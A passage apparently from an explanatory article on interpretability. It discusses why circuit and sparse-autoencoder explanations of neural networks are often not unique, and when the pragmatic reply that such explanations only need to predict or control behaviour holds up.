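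These results are compatible with Liu's theorem, which assumes that the form of the explanation is fixed in advance and that the network can be queried on any input. The XOR tests use only four combinations of inputs, apart from noise, so they constrain an explanation much less. More varied inputs might reduce the number of possible explanations of a language model's behavior. However, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

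They also discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but give the same predictions. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an SAE's reconstruction and downstream performance level off with less data than it needs to learn reproducible features. More training data may therefore make an SAE's features more reproducible without making it much more useful.

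The reply is convincing when researchers can test the intended use directly. For example, they can check a latent that flags medical text against labelled examples, whichever dictionary it came from. The reply is weaker when they rely on a latent in situations they have not tested. In their paper on causality, Joshi and colleagues argue that causal assumptions are needed to say when success on a test should carry over to new cases. For instance, the possible atoms for "golden retriever" all reconstruct the training pictures equally well, but switching on that latent alone would add a different vector to the activation in each dictionary. Later layers could respond differently to each vector.
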